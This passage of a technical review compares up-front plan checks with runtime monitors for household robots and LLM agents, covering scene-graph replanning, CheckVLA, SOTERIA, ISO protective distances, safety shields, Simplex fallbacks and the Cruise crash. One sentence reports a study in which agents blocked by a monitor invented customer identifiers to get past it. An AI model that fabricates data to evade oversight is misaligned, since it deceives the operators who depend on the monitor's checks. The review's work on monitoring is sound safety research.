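Existing systems do parts of this. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) lets an operator sign a robot's mission with an expiry time and conditions on the robot's state, and checks both for each action. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (Vijayakumar, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that comes closer to an approval tied to the scene. The planner handles objects discovered while the robot works, such as a block inside a closed container. Once it has decided that an object needs no action, the decision stands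 only as long as the object stays in the same region and keeps the same relation to the remaining plan.

The planner completed 92.1% of its simulated tasks, but its rules are about finishing the task. An object unrelated to the task triggers a correction only if it occupies a spot where the robot is due to put something, so a child standing beside the trivet would not trigger one. The software also treats consecutive pick-up and put-down steps as one unit and reviews the plan only after completing both. For an arm that can reach both stove and table without driving, the next review would come after it had put down the hot pan.

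### Comparing scene graphs before each subtask

A robot can check whether the scene resembles one in which the next step has worked before, rather than checking what has changed since the plan was approved. *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2026) does this with scene graphs. At the start of each subtask, the robot builds a graph from a colour and depth image and compares it with stored graphs for the same subtask. If none is similar enough, a language model judges whether the scene is suitable. If it is, the new graph is stored too. If not, the robot gets a new plan, such as taking a cup out of the coffee machine before putting a mug in.

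They compared three moments for replanning in a household simulator, using 100 failure cases from an existing collection and 150 of their own:

| When the robot replans | Success, existing cases | Success, new cases | Average time, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the whole task | 64.0% | 58.7% | 195 s |
| After it detects a failure | 67.8% | 66.7% | 169 s |
| Before a subtask | 72.0% | 78.7% | 143 s |

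On the existing cases, checking before each action gained only about four percentage points over replanning after a failure. An earlier version of the work, *Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025), found a far larger gain, 70% against 30%, on cases chosen to include irreversible failures. This is to be expected, because a robot can pick up a misplaced mug but can't unmix lettuce and wine or undo a burn. All the cases contain a failure, so the results don't show how often the method would interrupt a plan that was fine.

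The method could miss a person who enters the scene, because its similarity score is the average of three numbers: how well the objects match, how well the relations match, and whether each object has as many links as before. If a child with one link to the table appears in a kitchen graph with 20 objects and 30 relations, the object score drops to 20/21, the relation score drops to 30/31, and the third number hardly changes. The average stays above 0.95. Yu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.85 in their main experiments, so the robot would continue without consulting the language model. In a graph with only four objects and three relations, the same child would push the score below 0.85 and trigger a closer check. A safety rule about people therefore needs a separate test that doesn't depend on the average.

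### Is it true that no system does this?

Giberna, Fernandez-Cortizas and colleagues (2026), in *A Review Of Robotic World Models For Dynamic Environments*, state that "no current system monitors" whether an active plan still agrees with the changing world model, or replans when a change breaks the plan's preconditions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because PLANEX tested a plan against a changing record in 1971, and several systems from 2026 do so with modern models.

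*ProAct-VLM* (2026) tracks the scene while the robot moves, and stops to replan when an object relevant to the task appears or disappears. *GraphThink* (2026) keeps a scene graph up to date and decides after each subtask or error whether to keep the plan. *MoMaStage* (2026) verifies a plan before execution, repairs it when the outcome of a step makes the rest unworkable, and verifies the repaired plan. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) uses probabilities to account for unreliable vision. Its robot replans when the scene assumed by the plan becomes too improbable, when the next action appears unsafe, or when the plan ends without success.

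A few lines later, the review limits the claim to "the surveyed literature", and elsewhere in the same chapter it mentions planners that react when nodes in a scene graph change. *3D Scene Graphs* (2026), a paper on open problems in the field, supports a milder claim that is easier to defend, namely that planning with such graphs remains largely confined to static scenes that the robot can observe in full.

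Most of these systems test whether the task can still succeed, not whether it is still safe, which also leaves a gap close to the one the review describes. A child next to the pan would not fail that test, because the pan can still reach the trivet. RoboGuard and SafeGate test safety conditions against newer scenes, but there are no published reaction times for either.

### The middle of the carry

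A guard checks the scene at only one moment. Suppose the robot needs ten seconds to carry the pan and tests "nobody within 1.5 metres" just before it leaves. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 metres in that time. For the single test to cover the whole carry, it would have to check that nobody is within 17.5 metres (the original 1.5 plus those 16), even ignoring the robot's own movement. Hardly any home could meet that condition. Locking the kitchen door would also keep people out during the carry, if the household accepted it.

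The carry could instead be split into shorter pieces, with a check before each one. With one-second pieces, the radius shrinks to 3.1 metres, which is realistic in a large kitchen, but the checks must be fast. If each of the ten took 4.9 seconds, like a decision by the fastest model in the simulated city, the carry would last almost a minute. The robot would spend most of that time standing still with a hot pan, and each check would rely on pictures that were already several seconds old. A simple person detector could run many times a second, which would amount to monitoring the room throughout the carry.

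Unless the robot monitors the scene throughout an action, a violation can go unrecorded. If a child runs up to the pan five seconds into the carry and leaves the room by second nine, the guard is true at the start and the invariant is true at the end, so the robot logs no violation.

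## Can continuous monitoring replace checking the plan up front?

A runtime monitor that tested the rules many times a second would record the child who ran up to the pan and left again. Even if the robot can run such a monitor until the pan is on the trivet, it may still need the plan check at second 9, depending on what the monitor can determine before the run is finished.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

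A monitor reads events as the robot acts and returns a verdict on a rule after each one. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines three verdicts for rules in temporal logic. The verdict is *violated* if no possible continuation of the events so far satisfies the rule, *satisfied* if every continuation does, and *undecided* otherwise.

Take the burner rule from the pan example and the rule against carrying the hot pan near people, here called the person rule, with "near" meaning within 1.5 metres. The monitor's verdicts develop like this:

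| Second | Event | Burner rule | Person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Burner on, kitchen empty | undecided | undecided |
| 22 | Robot switches the burner off | satisfied | undecided |
| 30 | Robot sets off with the pan | satisfied | undecided |
| 32 | Child runs in, 3 metres from the pan | satisfied | undecided |
| 33 | Child is 1.4 metres from the pan | satisfied | violated |
| 36 | Child leaves the kitchen | satisfied | violated |
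| 45 | Pan is on the trivet | satisfied | violated |

The verdict on the burner rule is final at second 22, because nothing later can break it. The person rule can't be judged "satisfied" while the robot might carry a hot pan again, because somebody could still come close. Until the errand ends, its best possible verdict is "undecided", which an engineer can read as "no breach so far". A violation is permanent, so the verdict at second 45 still shows that the child was there.

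### Why the alarm comes with the breach

At second 32 the child is 3 metres away and heading for the pan, but the verdict is still "undecided", correctly, because the child might turn round. Bauer and colleagues prove that their monitor returns each final verdict as early as the record allows. For a plain safety rule, which says that something must never happen, that is usually when the rule is broken. An alarm at that moment is good enough for a log, but too late to keep the child away from the pan.

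The simplest way to get an earlier alarm is to add a margin to the limit. If the limit were 3.1 metres instead of 1.5, the alarm in the table would come at second 32, about a second before the breach.

Another way is prediction, which rules out some of the continuations. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describe monitors that consider only the runs that fit both the observations and a model of the system. Suppose the model includes the child's speed and the time the robot needs to change course. Once the child is so close that every remaining run ends in a breach, the monitor can return "violated" before the breach happens. It can also return "satisfied" early. If the robot locks the only door of an empty kitchen at second 28 and nobody can open it according to the model, every remaining run of the errand obeys the person rule. Both verdicts depend on the model being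 accurate, and the second would be wrong if a child had a key.

What the robot can observe also limits monitoring. Bollig gives an example in which runs with and without a fault produce identical observations, so no monitor can tell them apart. A child behind the counter, out of view of every camera, would be such a case. In another example, the monitor always detects the fault eventually, but the delay has no upper limit. If someone swaps the pan for one that looks the same from the side but is full of oil, the robot might not detect the difference until the oil spills over the rim.

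Predictions can also be statistical. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes a monitor called ProbGuard. It learns from past runs how likely an agent is to move from one situation to another, and it warns when a breach becomes too likely. In driving tests it warned up to 15.84 seconds ahead, without false alarms. In household tasks it cut unsafe behaviour by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks. The survey gives the driving result its lowest certainty rating, partly because the result comes from a single study.

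### Comparing the camera with a prediction

*CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies prediction inside an action chunk. Its VLA, which builds on π0.5, issues 50 movements at a time and carries out ten per second, so a chunk lasts five seconds. If the pan slips in the gripper after 1.5 seconds, the VLA on its own would not take a new image for another 3.5 seconds.

CheckVLA's monitor processes every new camera image during those five seconds. One neural network condenses the image into a list of numbers. A second network uses these numbers and the movements still to come to predict the numbers for the next few images. The paper calls this second network a world model, but it only makes predictions and doesn't keep a record of the scene. If the gripper is about to lift the pan, for instance, the pan should rise in the picture. When the next image arrives, the monitor measures how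 far it differs from the prediction. A third network converts the last 32 mismatches into a risk score between 0 and 1. A single odd image, caused by a shadow or a bump, has little effect on the score, but a mismatch that persists or grows raises it.

The monitor raises an alarm when the risk *r_t* at step *t* exceeds a threshold:

δ_t = μ_t + q̂ σ_t

Here μ_t and σ_t are the average and standard deviation of the risk at that step in successful runs. To set q̂, Liu and colleagues took the highest value of (*r_t* − μ_t)/σ_t at any step in each of another 400 successful runs. They set q̂ to the 381st smallest of these values, because 401 × 0.95 = 380.95, which rounds up to 381. The 19 runs with higher values would have set off the alarm. If μ_t were 0.10, σ_t 0.05 and q̂ 4, the alarm would go off at a risk above 0.30.

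This procedure gives a guarantee:

P(*r_t* > δ_t at some step | the run would succeed undisturbed) ≤ 5%

The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the 400 calibration runs, with the same VLA and the same monitor. It limits how often the monitor interferes for the first time in a run that needed no help, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. Liu and colleagues state that it does not cover missed failures, later interventions, safety after a repair or a change in conditions.

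After an alarm, the same VLA computes a new chunk. This takes about 286 milliseconds, during which the robot carries out three more movements from the old chunk. The new chunk has to start from where those movements leave the arm. The further the risk was above the threshold, the more the new chunk departs from the old one. In an illustration in the paper, an object slips at step 15, the alarm comes at step 20, and the first corrected movement comes at step 23, 0.8 seconds after the slip.

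### How well the prediction works

Liu and colleagues tested the monitor in simulated kitchens. In 1,080 runs they knocked an object or the robot's base, shifted a joint briefly or moved an object. An alarm counted as timely if it came after the disturbance began and early enough for one of the tested repairs to save the task. They calibrated each of the detectors below to a false-alarm target of 5%:

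| Detector | Timely alarms | Tasks completed despite the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 77.9% | 47.6% |
| Best detector based on the VLA's internal state at the start of a chunk | 68.6% | 43.7% |
| Predictor without information about the movements | 48.6% | 35.2% |
| Predictor trained with shuffled movements | 37.9% | 31.0% |

Knowing the robot's movements helps so much because the robot causes many of the changes in the picture. Without this information, a predictor can't easily distinguish a pan that the gripper is lifting from one that somebody else is moving.

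On the benchmark's standard tasks, without added disturbances, the robot with CheckVLA succeeded 36.1% of the time. A robot that replanned at fixed intervals succeeded 27.6% of the time, with almost the same number of calls to the VLA. Better timing of those calls accounts for 3.9 percentage points of the 8.5-point difference. The rest comes from how CheckVLA adapts the new chunk and from a memory of completed steps.

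Moved objects are the disturbance most relevant to a swapped or displaced pan. CheckVLA gave a timely alarm in 76.2% of runs with moved objects, and in 68.7% when the researchers excluded moved objects from the monitor's training. So it can detect some kinds of change that were absent from its training, though less reliably.

All these figures measure task failures in simulation, not harm to people. During training, Liu and colleagues labelled a deviation as harmless if the task still succeeded afterwards. In the kitchen example, the pan can reach its trivet with the child standing beside it, so a monitor trained on such labels might not raise an alarm. Even if it did, the same VLA would generate the robot's new movements, and the robot would not necessarily stop. A household robot would therefore need a separate monitor for the person rule, with its own detector for people.

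### False alarms and missed alarms

Because most errands go well, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces many needless alarms. Suppose something goes wrong in 10 out of 1,000 errands and the other 990 would succeed undisturbed. At the rates that Liu and colleagues measured, the monitor would catch about eight of the ten problems in time and miss two. It would also raise an alarm in about 48 of the 990 good errands, or about six needless alarms for every useful one.

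Better training can reduce one kind of error without greatly increasing the other. Adding examples of harmless deviations to the training reduced false alarms under harmless changes, such as a shaking camera, from 14.8% to 6.5%, while timely detection fell only from 79.0% to 77.9%. For a given monitor, lowering the alarm threshold catches more problems but also interrupts more errands.

How many interruptions are worth accepting depends on the costs. If *p* is the probability that something is really wrong, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a needless alarm, an alarm is worthwhile when

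*p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a household considers a burn 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, the robot should pause as soon as the probability of a burn exceeds about 0.1%. CheckVLA's calibration instead fixes the rate of needless alarms first, and the detection rate depends on that choice. This is reasonable for saving failed tasks, but for a rule about people, an engineer would want to limit missed alarms first.

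### The monitor's own gap

A monitor also acts on observations that are already slightly old. Its gap has three parts:

gap = sampling interval + perception delay + decision time

CheckVLA takes an image every 100 milliseconds, so it can miss an event for up to that long. Processing the image and scoring the risk takes up to 16.4 milliseconds in 95% of cases, and computing a new chunk takes about 286 milliseconds. The total delay is roughly 0.4 seconds, in which a person walks 64 centimetres. This assumes a single image is enough to raise the alarm. In the paper's illustration, the risk took five steps to cross the threshold, which would raise the total to about 0.8 seconds, in which a person walks 1.3 metres. A real camera would add further delay.

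Still, this 0.4-second gap is about a hundredth of the 45-second gap for putting the pan down. An attacker can't swap two pans by hand in that time, so a monitor that tracks the pan continuously would make the swap much harder to hide, as long as the pan stays in view.

The benefit of continuous monitoring depends on the monitor's speed, and most of it would be lost if a language model needed several seconds for each verdict. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) proposes using language models to help monitors predict what will happen next, but warns that their answers may take too long for driving or medical robotics. Smaller models, or predictions prepared in advance, may be necessary.

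### The case for monitoring alone

If a monitor reduces the gap from 45 seconds to less than one, an engineer might reasonably ask whether the up-front check is still needed. Some robots also have no complete plan to check. A VLA produces its movements a chunk at a time, and many language models choose the next action only after they have the result of the last one. Dantas and colleagues note that checking up front requires the complete plan, while a monitor can check each action as it comes.

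Ferrando adds that formal methods typically assume complete and accurate models, which aren't available in an open environment. A monitor only has to detect a breach when one occurs or approaches, so it doesn't need a list of everything that might happen in a kitchen.

Monitoring is also usually less work, because a plan checker has to consider every run the plan allows, while a monitor follows only the run taking place. Most of the monitors that Bauer and colleagues generated for a standard collection of rule patterns were small, with fewer than 100 states and transitions. A monitor can also supervise a system whose inner workings nobody understands, such as a large neural network.

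Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a compromise to address the same difficulties in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*. They note that earlier checks for robot programs typically assume complete knowledge of the surroundings, although obstacles move and the robot's map may be incomplete. Their system, VeBot, checks the program up to the first instruction that it can't yet judge, such as a drive into an unmapped area. The robot carries out the approved part and updates its map, and VeBot continues from there. VeBot therefore still checks each segment before it runs, but uses a recent record of the scene. However, the robot may already be halfway through a task when VeBot finds that the next segment is impossible.

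### Every step allowed, no safe step left

Getting stuck halfway can be dangerous in itself, even if nothing in the house changes. Suppose the table is in a dining room next to the kitchen, and the door between the rooms closes by itself. The robot can push the door open from the kitchen, but to get back it has to pull the handle, which takes an empty gripper. The trivet is in the dishwasher. Nobody is at home, and the household has two rules:

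- The robot may put a hot pan down only on the stove or on a trivet.
- It may hold a hot pan for at most 60 seconds, because the pads of its gripper soften.

A monitor that tests the rules before each step would reach these verdicts:

| Step | Does the step break a rule? | Safe options afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `grasp(pan)` | No, so the robot goes ahead | Return the pan to the stove, or carry it away |
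| `goto(table)` | No, so the robot goes ahead | None |
| `place(pan, trivet)` | Blocked, there is no trivet | None |

In the dining room, the robot can't put the pan down without breaking the first rule. It can't return to the kitchen with a full gripper, and if it waits, it breaks the second rule after 60 seconds. The monitor judged every step correctly, but the robot still ended up with no safe action because it went through the door, a step that breaks no rule by itself.

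A plan check finds the problem before the robot moves. The scene record shows no trivet on the table, so the last step will fail, and the checker can work backwards from that step. The dining room is a dead end for a robot with a hot pan, so the robot must fetch the trivet before it goes through the door. PLANEX's 1971 table would also have caught this, because it lists "trivet free" as a condition from the first step onwards.

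A monitor that looks somewhat further ahead doesn't solve the problem. In *Plug in the Safety Chip*, Yang, Raman and colleagues (2024) built one for robots that take their actions from a language model. It uses an automaton for the rules to block any action after which the rules could no longer be satisfied. In the dining room, that automaton still has a path to success, which is to put the pan on a trivet in time. It doesn't represent the door or the dishwasher. Yang and colleagues write that their monitor can detect any violation in advance only if it has perfect knowledge of the current facts and of each action's effects.

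Supporters of monitoring alone could have the robot simulate the rest of its plan before every step. This would work, but it amounts to repeating plan verification with newer scene records, and the first simulation would be the check before the start. The disagreement is therefore more about when to look ahead than whether to do it, and the last useful time is before the robot takes a step it can't undo.

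Blocking actions without looking ahead can also cause the task to fail. In their survey, Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that handled customer transactions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both correctly and safely. When blocked, the agents invented customer identifiers to get past the monitor and got stuck in repeated attempts. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and gives it the lowest certainty rating because it comes from a single study with two models.

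Monitoring does not have to reduce task success. Another system in the survey, Agent-C, replaces a forbidden call with a permitted one while the model is still writing it. With Agent-C, GPT-5 obeyed the rules in every case, and its task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The problem in the first study seems to be that the agent had no alternative action after a block, much like the robot in the dining room.

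Dantas and colleagues conclude that each method lacks what the other offers. Checking before the start can cover the whole plan, but only if the plan is finite and already written. A monitor can handle actions that an agent chooses as it goes, but can't check them before the agent chooses them. They found no system that does both for long, open-ended tasks.

### A verified plan with a monitor

For more limited tasks, engineers can combine the two methods. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) does this for software agents that handle airline bookings, retail orders and files. A language model writes a plan with branches, so the next step can depend on the result of the last one. Before the agent acts, a theorem prover tests whether every call meets the requirements of its tool, whether every path through the plan obeys the rules, and whether the plan can ever get stuck. The last test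 addresses the dining-room problem. If the plan fails a test, the model gets an explanation and up to eight attempts to repair it.

During the run, a monitor checks each call against the rules and blocks any that break them. The agent can then look in the plan for another way to continue. If the model's repairs fail, Soteria uses the best partly verified plan and relies on the monitor to enforce the remaining rules.

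Checking the plan up front also helps with duties that an agent must fulfil later. One rule for file tasks requires the agent to read a file back after writing to it. A step-by-step monitor can block a forbidden write, but it can't make the agent read the file afterwards. Soteria checks in advance that every successful path includes this read, and checks at the end that the agent has done it. A kitchen rule such as "wash the pan after use" would need the same two checks.

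He and colleagues tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four language models and recorded no rule violations. With the other safeguards that they tested, at most 93% of runs were free of violations. For two of the models, they also added Soteria's parts one at a time on 50 airline tasks:

| Version | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Correct and safe, GPT-5.4-mini | Correct and safe, Gemini 3 Flash |
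|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 13 | 27 | 44% | 32% |
| Verified plan | 10 | 24 | 46% | 32% |
| Verified plan with reusable parts | 12 | 22 | 50% | 38% |
| The same, with the monitor | 0 | 0 | 60% | 62% |

Verification alone achieved little, because the agents could depart from the plan and often broke rules when they did. The monitor removed the remaining violations, as expected, since it blocks calls according to the same rules used for scoring. The rise in the share of correct and safe tasks is more informative, because it suggests that the blocks did not leave the agents stuck, unlike in the study of the verifier tax.

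The table shows that a plan check can't replace monitoring, but it has no row for the monitor without a verified plan, so it doesn't show how much the plan check adds to monitoring. The other monitors in the comparison did worse, but they also enforced their rules differently. For robots, the case for keeping the plan check rests more on examples like the dining room than on Soteria's figures.

Soteria also operates in an easier setting than a robot would. It tests a tool call just before the call runs, which suits a booking system that responds almost at once but not a 15-second carry, during which the scene can change. Its plan check assumes that each tool behaves as described, and Soteria aborts the run if a result contradicts the description. Aborting works for a booking, which can stay half-finished until somebody looks at it, but a robot can't just stop and wait while holding a hot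 pan.

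## How early must an alarm come, and what should the robot do then?

How much warning a robot needs depends on its speed, its reaction time and the speed of the people around it. Factory engineers calculate this with a formula, which shows which part of a robot's software is fast enough to control the stop.

### The protective distance

Many industrial robots that share a space with workers use speed and separation monitoring, which lets the robot move while people are far enough away but requires it to have stopped before anyone can reach it. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covered the method in the 2016 technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The current standard for industrial robot installations, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (ISO 10218-2:2025), incorporates most of that specification and has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

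Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the specification's equation for the minimum distance. With constant speeds, it comes down to

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z.

The person walks at speed v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and its stopping time T_s. The robot continues at speed v_r until it reacts, then travels the distance B while braking. The intrusion distance C is how far the person's arm can reach past the sensor's boundary before the sensor detects it. Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

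Suppose a person walks towards the pan robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards the person at 1 metre per second. The robot brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 seconds. The table leaves out C and Z and compares two reaction times: 0.1 seconds, and the 5.8 seconds that Claude Fable 5.1 averaged in the simulated city.

| | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 5.8 s |
|---|---|---|
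| Person's travel until the robot stands still | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 6.1 = 9.76 m |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 0.10 m | 5.80 m |
| Robot's braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Protective distance | 0.89 m | 15.71 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to the distance the robot needs. If the robot reacts quickly, halving its speed with the same brakes reduces that distance from 0.89 metres to 0.49. With the slow reaction, driving slowly hardly helps, because the person's walking makes up most of the distance.

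The arithmetic is the same in a kitchen, even though the pan robot is outside the ISO standard's scope. The standard excludes household products and places open to the public, and it does not cover the hazards of robots on mobile platforms or of dangerous loads such as molten metal.

### Which layer may hold the stop?

For the child who came in 3 metres from the pan, the robot has to react within 0.91 seconds to be standing still before the child arrives. If it must be standing still by the time the child is 1.5 metres away, based on the person rule, it has only 0.33 seconds. CheckVLA's monitor takes about 0.4 seconds to produce a corrected movement, so it would just miss that deadline.

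A language model that takes seconds to answer therefore can't be relied on to stop the robot. The motion controller or a separate safety controller should do that, using a person detector that runs many times a second. The language model can still request a stop or choose a quieter route, but the controller must be able to brake without the model's approval, and the model must not be able to override it. Otherwise a slow or manipulated model could keep the robot moving.

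Some formulas for a robot's stopping distance don't account for a person's movement. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a review of safety checks for robots controlled by AI models, gives the example of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. It needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a 20-centimetre margin. If a blocked view means the sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of free space, the robot should not make the movement, however confident the model is.

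This calculation is right for a pallet, which doesn't move. But a person walking towards the robot covers another 1.6 metres in the one second it takes to react and stop, which raises the distance needed to 2.55 metres. A check designed for pallets could therefore approve a movement that is unsafe near people.

### One cycle of a fail-safe controller

A robot that always keeps the full protective distance will stop whenever somebody is nearby, even if their paths cannot cross. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich uses a more precise check. Their software computes a reachable set for each part of the person's body, which contains every place that part could get to within a given time. It also keeps a fail-safe trajectory ready, a braking path it has already checked.

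Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, put such a check underneath a planner that had learned by trial and error. The planner chose a new target position for the arm every 200 milliseconds, and the safety software checked the movement every 4 milliseconds. One cycle goes roughly like this:

1. The sensors report where the person's joints are. The software encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, with enough room for measurement error.
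2. The software takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended movement and adds a braking path that follows the same route to a standstill.
3. It enlarges the person's capsules to cover everywhere the body could be before the arm stops. It also puts capsules around the space that the arm would sweep through.
4. If the two groups of capsules don't overlap at any time before the stop, the robot makes the 4-millisecond movement and stores the new braking path. If they do overlap, it follows the braking path stored in an earlier cycle.

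The software does all this while the robot is still carrying out the previous movement. A check takes half a millisecond on average.

The safety proof works by induction. The robot starts at rest, which counts as safe. It makes a movement only if a checked braking path begins where that movement ends, so it can always stop in time. The proof holds whatever the planner proposes.

This check also has a gap, but unlike the plan check, it doesn't rely on people staying where they are. It looks ahead only for the time the robot needs to stop, about 0.3 seconds for the pan robot, and allows for the person moving in any direction during that time. A person moving at 1.6 metres per second could cover about half a metre before the robot stops, so each capsule grows by that much.

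### Tests with human movement

Thumm and Althoff tested the method in simulation with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and works with a wrench. They varied the person's position and starting time. With random targets for the arm, the planner had a dangerous collision in about 20% of runs without the safety check and in none with it. Both versions reached their target in about 65% of runs.

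In about 10% of the runs with the check, the recorded person walked into the robot after it had stopped. Thumm and Althoff count this as a safe collision, which is reasonable for a bare arm but not for one holding a hot pan. In another 25%, the robot ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking its way.

In a second test, the person stood on the direct route. The unprotected planner still collided in about 25% of runs late in training and never learned to go around the person. The protected planner had no dangerous collisions and did learn to go around, probably because collisions no longer ended its practice runs early.

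A later version, called SARA shield, also permits gentle contact. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, recorded six people doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving in screws, next to a robot that was switched to standstill. They then simulated how far the robot would have got along its path under different safety rules, compared with a robot that ignored people:

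| Safety rule | Share of the path completed |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% |
| Stop at the last possible moment, using reachable sets | 59.2% |
| SARA shield: allow contact, but only below an energy limit | 92.6% |

In a trial with a real arm and a person working beside it, the last two rules achieved 55.9% and 93.7%. The result therefore changed little when people knew that the robot was moving.

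The energy limits depend on the body part and the shape of the tool. For blunt contact with the face, the limit is 0.11 joules. In one collision test, the arm had an effective mass of 4.3 kilograms, so it could touch a face at no more than about 0.23 metres per second. SARA shield also distinguishes pushing a person who can give way from clamping them, for example between the arm and a table. With sharp or edged tools, the limits for clamping are much lower. The arm stayed within all the limits when it collided with measuring equipment that stood in for the human body.

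None of these limits covers burns. A hot pan can injure someone at any speed, so the pan robot would need the stricter rule against all contact and would spend a good part of its working time stopped.

### What the proof assumes

The guarantee depends on an assumed maximum speed for people. Thumm and colleagues assume that no part of the body approaches the robot faster than 1.6 metres per second, while the 2022 paper uses 2, and both cite ISO 13855. A child running at 3 metres per second exceeds both. In the example with the 0.1-second reaction, this child would need a protective distance of 1.45 metres instead of 0.89.

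Both papers also assume that the robot can measure where people are, within a known error. The 2024 version also allows for a known maximum delay. In the real trial, a motion-tracking system measured people's positions. Thumm and colleagues write that laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. But a home robot's sensors can miss a child behind the counter, and the software computes no reachable set for someone it has not detected. A cautious designer could make the software treat every hidden corner as if a person were about to come out, but the robot would then stop much more often.

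SARA shield also assumes that people don't deliberately move into painful contact with the robot. This is sensible for a workplace, but an attacker could push someone into the robot, and a toddler may reach for it.

### A simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s for upgrading control software in running systems, uses a similar idea. A complex controller runs the system as long as things go well, and a simple, thoroughly verified controller stands by. A switch hands control to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system safe.

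The difficulty is knowing when to switch. *SHARP* (2021), a paper on robots that move among people, defines this point mathematically. Let Ω be a set of situations that contains no failures, such as collisions. A safe policy can keep the robot inside Ω whatever the person does. The robot may then carry out any command u that its main controller proposes, unless the next situation could lie outside Ω:

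- if every possible next situation is in Ω, carry out u;
- otherwise, carry out the command of the safe policy.

For the pan robot, the language model and the VLA would be the complex controller. The simple controller might only be able to take the pan back to the stove and put it down. Ω then contains only situations from which the robot could do this in time. At about second 37, the robot is halfway across the room, and going back takes seven seconds. A child 3 metres away could reach the pan in two, so this situation is not in Ω and the robot should never have entered it. To make the trip acceptable, the household would have to change something else, such as closing the kitchen door.

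A Simplex design therefore has to specify, before the robot sets off, what the robot will do if something goes wrong at each point of the route. The plan check is a good time to work this out. It could reject any route with a stretch that has no workable fallback, or add a heatproof surface halfway where the robot can leave the pan.

The simple controller should also have its own view of the room. If it relies on the same scene record as the complex one, neither controller will detect a person missing from that record.

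### When standing still is dangerous

The proof by Thumm and Althoff treats a stopped robot as safe. This holds for an empty arm bolted to a table, but there are many situations in which a robot should do something else:

| Situation | Danger of freezing | Possible alternative | What the robot must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| It holds a hot pan and a child is coming | The child can still touch the pan | Turn the pan away and back off | Where the child is and what is behind the robot |
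| It is in a doorway | People can't get out or reach someone who needs help | Roll clear of the door | Which side is free |
| It balances on two wheels or legs | It falls over if the motors lose power | Keep balancing on the spot | That it has room to sway |
| It presses a hand against the table | The pressure continues | Release the hand | What it has trapped and which way to move |

Cutting the power immediately is a simple and reliable way to stop a robot, but a balancing robot needs powered motors to stay upright, and some arms may sag or drop what they hold without power. A controlled stop keeps the motors on, so it depends on working software.

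Retreating also has limits. If the child walks towards the pan from 3 metres away, a stationary robot has 0.9 seconds before the child is within 1.5 metres. Backing away at 1 metre per second extends this to at most 2.5 seconds, assuming the robot can reverse instantly. The robot cannot outrun the child, but the extra time may be enough for a parent to call out.

*Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) is a recall notice for 1,194 vehicles from the robotaxi company Cruise. Their software could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind, which, according to the notice, can increase the risk of a crash.

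The alternatives to freezing require more knowledge, as the last column of the table shows, so a more helpful fallback is also easier to get wrong. A robot can cut its speed to zero without knowing who is in the room, but it needs a correct picture of the space behind it to back away safely.

### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco carried out a fallback manoeuvre based on an incorrect model of the scene. A human driver had hit a pedestrian on a crossing and thrown her into the next lane, in the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began the fallback manoeuvre, pulling over with her still underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

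Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how the company had dealt with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed the law firm's report with the California Public Utilities Commission. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, put together a timeline from both investigations, counted from the moment the Cruise car hit the pedestrian:

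| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 s | The pedestrian enters the car's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 s | The car issues steering and braking commands |
| 0 s | The car hits her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | The car comes to a standstill |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The software registers the wheel slip and begins to slow the car |
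| 8.8 s | The car stops for good |

The alarm came late. Koopman reports that, according to Exponent's analysis, the car could have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had started braking as soon as she entered its lane. It took another 0.53 seconds to issue the command and covered about 4.4 of the 6.6 metres in that time. Cruise, however, wrote in its public summary that the car "unavoidably struck her".

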